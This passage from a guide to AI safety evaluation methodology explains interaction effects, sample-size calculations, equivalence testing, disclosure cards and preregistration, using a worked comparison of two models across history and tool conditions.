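| Model A | 94% | 90% | 92% | 76% |
| Model B | 90% | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| A's lead | +4 points | +2 | +4 | −8 |

Model A is safer than Model B in three of the four conditions, but B is safer by 8 points in the fourth, when the history is long and the tools are on. Averaged over all four, A scores 88% and B 87.5%, so an evaluator who reported only the averages would call the models about equally safe.

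To see whether history affects the models differently, calculate how much each one changes and subtract:

interaction = (A long − A short) − (B long − B short)

without tools: (90 − 94) − (88 − 90) = −4 + 2 = −2 points

with tools: (76 − 92) − (84 − 88) = −16 + 4 = −12 points

Without tools, a long history lowers A's score by 2 points more than it lowers B's. With tools, the gap is 12 points. The average interaction is −7 points. Tools increase A's extra sensitivity to history by 10 points, which is a result in its own right.

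If we treat all the responses as independent, the 95% margins of error are about 4 points for the average of −7, 6 for the −12, 5 for the −2 and 8 for the difference of 10. So the evaluator has good evidence that history affects the two models differently overall, but only just enough to say that tools make this difference larger. The −2 could easily be due to chance.

The evaluator also needs to decide in advance whether to compare changes in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose a long history raises one model's unsafe rate from 2% to 4% and another's from 10% to 20%. The second model's rate rises five times as much in percentage points, but both rates double. Percentage points are usually more useful for safety because they translate directly into numbers of unsafe responses.

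### How many responses are enough

The number of responses depends on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. For two separate groups with safe rates p and q, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

responses per group ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For a fall from 90% to 84.2%, this gives

7.85 × (0.090 + 0.133) / 0.058² ≈ 520

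About 500 independent responses per group therefore give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5.8 points. Much smaller tests are common, and with 100 responses per group, the same fall would usually go undetected.

Interactions need more data because they combine four measured rates instead of two, and each rate adds its own random error. Detecting an interaction of 5.8 points takes about twice as many responses in each of four groups, or roughly four times as many in total:

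| What the evaluator wants to detect | Size | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|
| A difference between two groups | 5.8 points | about 1,040 |
| A different effect of history on two models | 5.8 points | about 4,160 |
| The same, but half as large | 2.9 points | about 16,600 |

The eight-cell design has 8 × 520 = 4,160 responses, just enough to detect the interaction between model and history averaged over the two tool settings. Reliably detecting a 5.8-point change in that interaction between the tool settings would take about 16,600 responses. These figures are approximate because they assume similar random error in every cell.

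It is important that the responses are independent. If an evaluator asks 50 questions ten times each, the 500 responses contain much less information about new questions than responses to 500 different questions would. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 500 responses are worth about 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 91 independent responses. Similarly, if all 520 requests follow one long conversation, the test measures the effect of that conversation, so the evaluator should use many different conversations.

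Pairing, or giving both models the same requests, reduces the number of requests needed to detect a difference. Some requests are hard for every model, and pairing ensures that neither model gets an unusually hard set by chance. The evaluator then analyzes the difference on each request, not just the two overall rates. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, detecting the fall from 90% to 84.2% takes about 265 paired requests instead of 520 separate ones per model. Pairing helps little if the models' failures are uncorrelated.

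Another NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), offers a more flexible method. It uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each item is and how well each AI model performs. On results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler ones. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, but the method could also suit a crossed safety test.

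### Showing that two models are about equally safe

To support a claim that two models are equally safe, an evaluator has to state the largest difference that would not matter and then show that the models differ by no more than that. A result that is not statistically significant isn't enough, since a small test may miss a large difference.

Suppose the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points, and A and B give safe responses 90% and 89% of the time. The standard way to test for equivalence at the 5% level is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether the whole interval falls between −5 and +5 points.

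| Responses per model | 90% interval for A's lead | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.1 to +8.1 | Not established |
| 500 | −2.2 to +4.2 | Yes |

Neither test finds a significant difference, but only the larger one supports a claim that the models are about equally safe. If both models' true rate is 90%, about 620 independent responses per model give an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. Showing that they are within 2 points, with the same chance of success, takes about 3,850 responses per model.

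The evaluator should base the equivalence margin on the harm that a difference of that size could cause. At 1,000 risky requests a day, a margin of 5 percentage points allows up to 50 additional unsafe responses a day, which might be acceptable for mild rudeness but not for instructions on self-harm. The evaluator must choose the margin before the test, because a margin chosen afterward could be made wide enough to count almost any two models as equivalent.

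The same method applies to a claim that a condition doesn't matter. In the eight-cell example without tools, the interaction between model and history was −2 points, with a 90% interval from −6.2 to +2.2. That interval extends beyond −5, so the evaluator can't claim that history affects the models about equally, even in the condition where they looked most alike.

### Disclosure after a favorable choice

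Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card, called a GRID card, to accompany a published score. It has six parts:

- the exact settings, including the prompt template, the sampling and an identifier for the model's weights
- the score under those settings
- the lowest, average and highest scores across a named set of other configurations
- how often a change of configuration would alter a pass or fail verdict
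- how stable the model's rank is among a declared list of models
- a statement of what the evaluator did not vary

The range of scores is the most useful addition to an ordinary report. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B averaged 51.9% across 48 configurations, with scores ranging from 37.3% to 69.5%. With an illustrative pass mark of 50%, it passed in 24 of the 48, so two different configurations picked at random would give opposite results 51.1% of the time. A company could truthfully publish the 69.5% with all its settings, but readers could see from the rest of the card how unusual that score was.

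Li and colleagues acknowledge that the card doesn't stop evaluators from choosing a favorable configuration first and disclosing it afterwards, or from choosing other configurations that make the score look stable. In the eight-cell example, A's developer could publish only the results with short histories. A would lead by 4 points both with and without tools, and every number on the card would be true. The statement of what the evaluator did not vary would have to mention long histories, but readers couldn't tell from it that the ranking reverses there.

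Li and colleagues suggest that an authority other than the company making the claim should govern a regulatory version of the card. That version would also cover system prompts, moderation, routing, API version and region, which their own tests left out.

Preregistration is another remedy. The evaluator records the plan before collecting data and later explains any departures from it. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, includes these explanations in its final report. The Network calls preregistration best practice and recommends that evaluators approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start testing the model. But a developer can test its own model privately, find the favorable configuration and then preregister it. The safest arrangement is for someone with no stake in the result to choose the conditions before either developer has seen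 the test items.

### Keeping the cost down

Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. V3AST-Bench required about 86,500 agent runs, and repeating them with four wordings at each of three temperatures would have multiplied that by twelve. An evaluator with a small budget might reasonably object that no fair comparison is affordable.

The evaluator doesn't need to fully cross most conditions, only those that the claim is about and any others that are likely to affect the models differently and could change the conclusion. For the assistants in the example, these are history and tools. The evaluator can sample minor variations in wording, the order of answer options, the choice of worked examples and the particular conversation used as a long history. This means assigning them to items at random and giving both models the same assignment.

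Testing every request with all four wordings would raise the eight-cell test from 4,160 responses to 16,640. Sampling one wording for each request keeps the total at 4,160, with each wording used for 130 of the 520 requests in every cell. The result then describes average performance across the four wordings, and no model can benefit from a wording that the others didn't receive. However, the evaluator can't measure precisely how each wording affects each model.

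Sampling combinations of settings at random is also better than changing one setting at a time from a default. Li and colleagues found that no single setting dominated on any of their benchmarks, so one-at-a-time tests would understate how much scores can vary when several settings change together.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* provides a method for estimating the full distribution of a model's scores over a large pool of prompt templates from a limited number of runs. The median represents typical performance, while the bottom 5% shows what a user who is bad at writing prompts might get. For safety, that lower end may matter more than the average. The estimates depend on which templates the evaluator puts in the pool.

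Changing the judge is easier than changing any part of the model's input, because the evaluator can store the responses and score them again. Human labels cost more than automated scores, but the evaluator needs them for only a sample of each model's responses.

Leaving out cells is a riskier way to save money. Suppose the evaluator in the example could afford only half of the eight cells and chose these four:

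| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% (no tools) | 76% (tools) |
| Model B | 88% (tools) | 88% (no tools) |

This design would give an interaction of (76 − 94) − (88 − 88) = −18 points, even though each model, history length and tool setting appears twice. The true average is −7. The other 11 points come from the tools, which were on for A's long histories and B's short ones. If the budget can't cover eight cells, the evaluator should use one tool setting, test both models with both history lengths and limit the claim to that setting.
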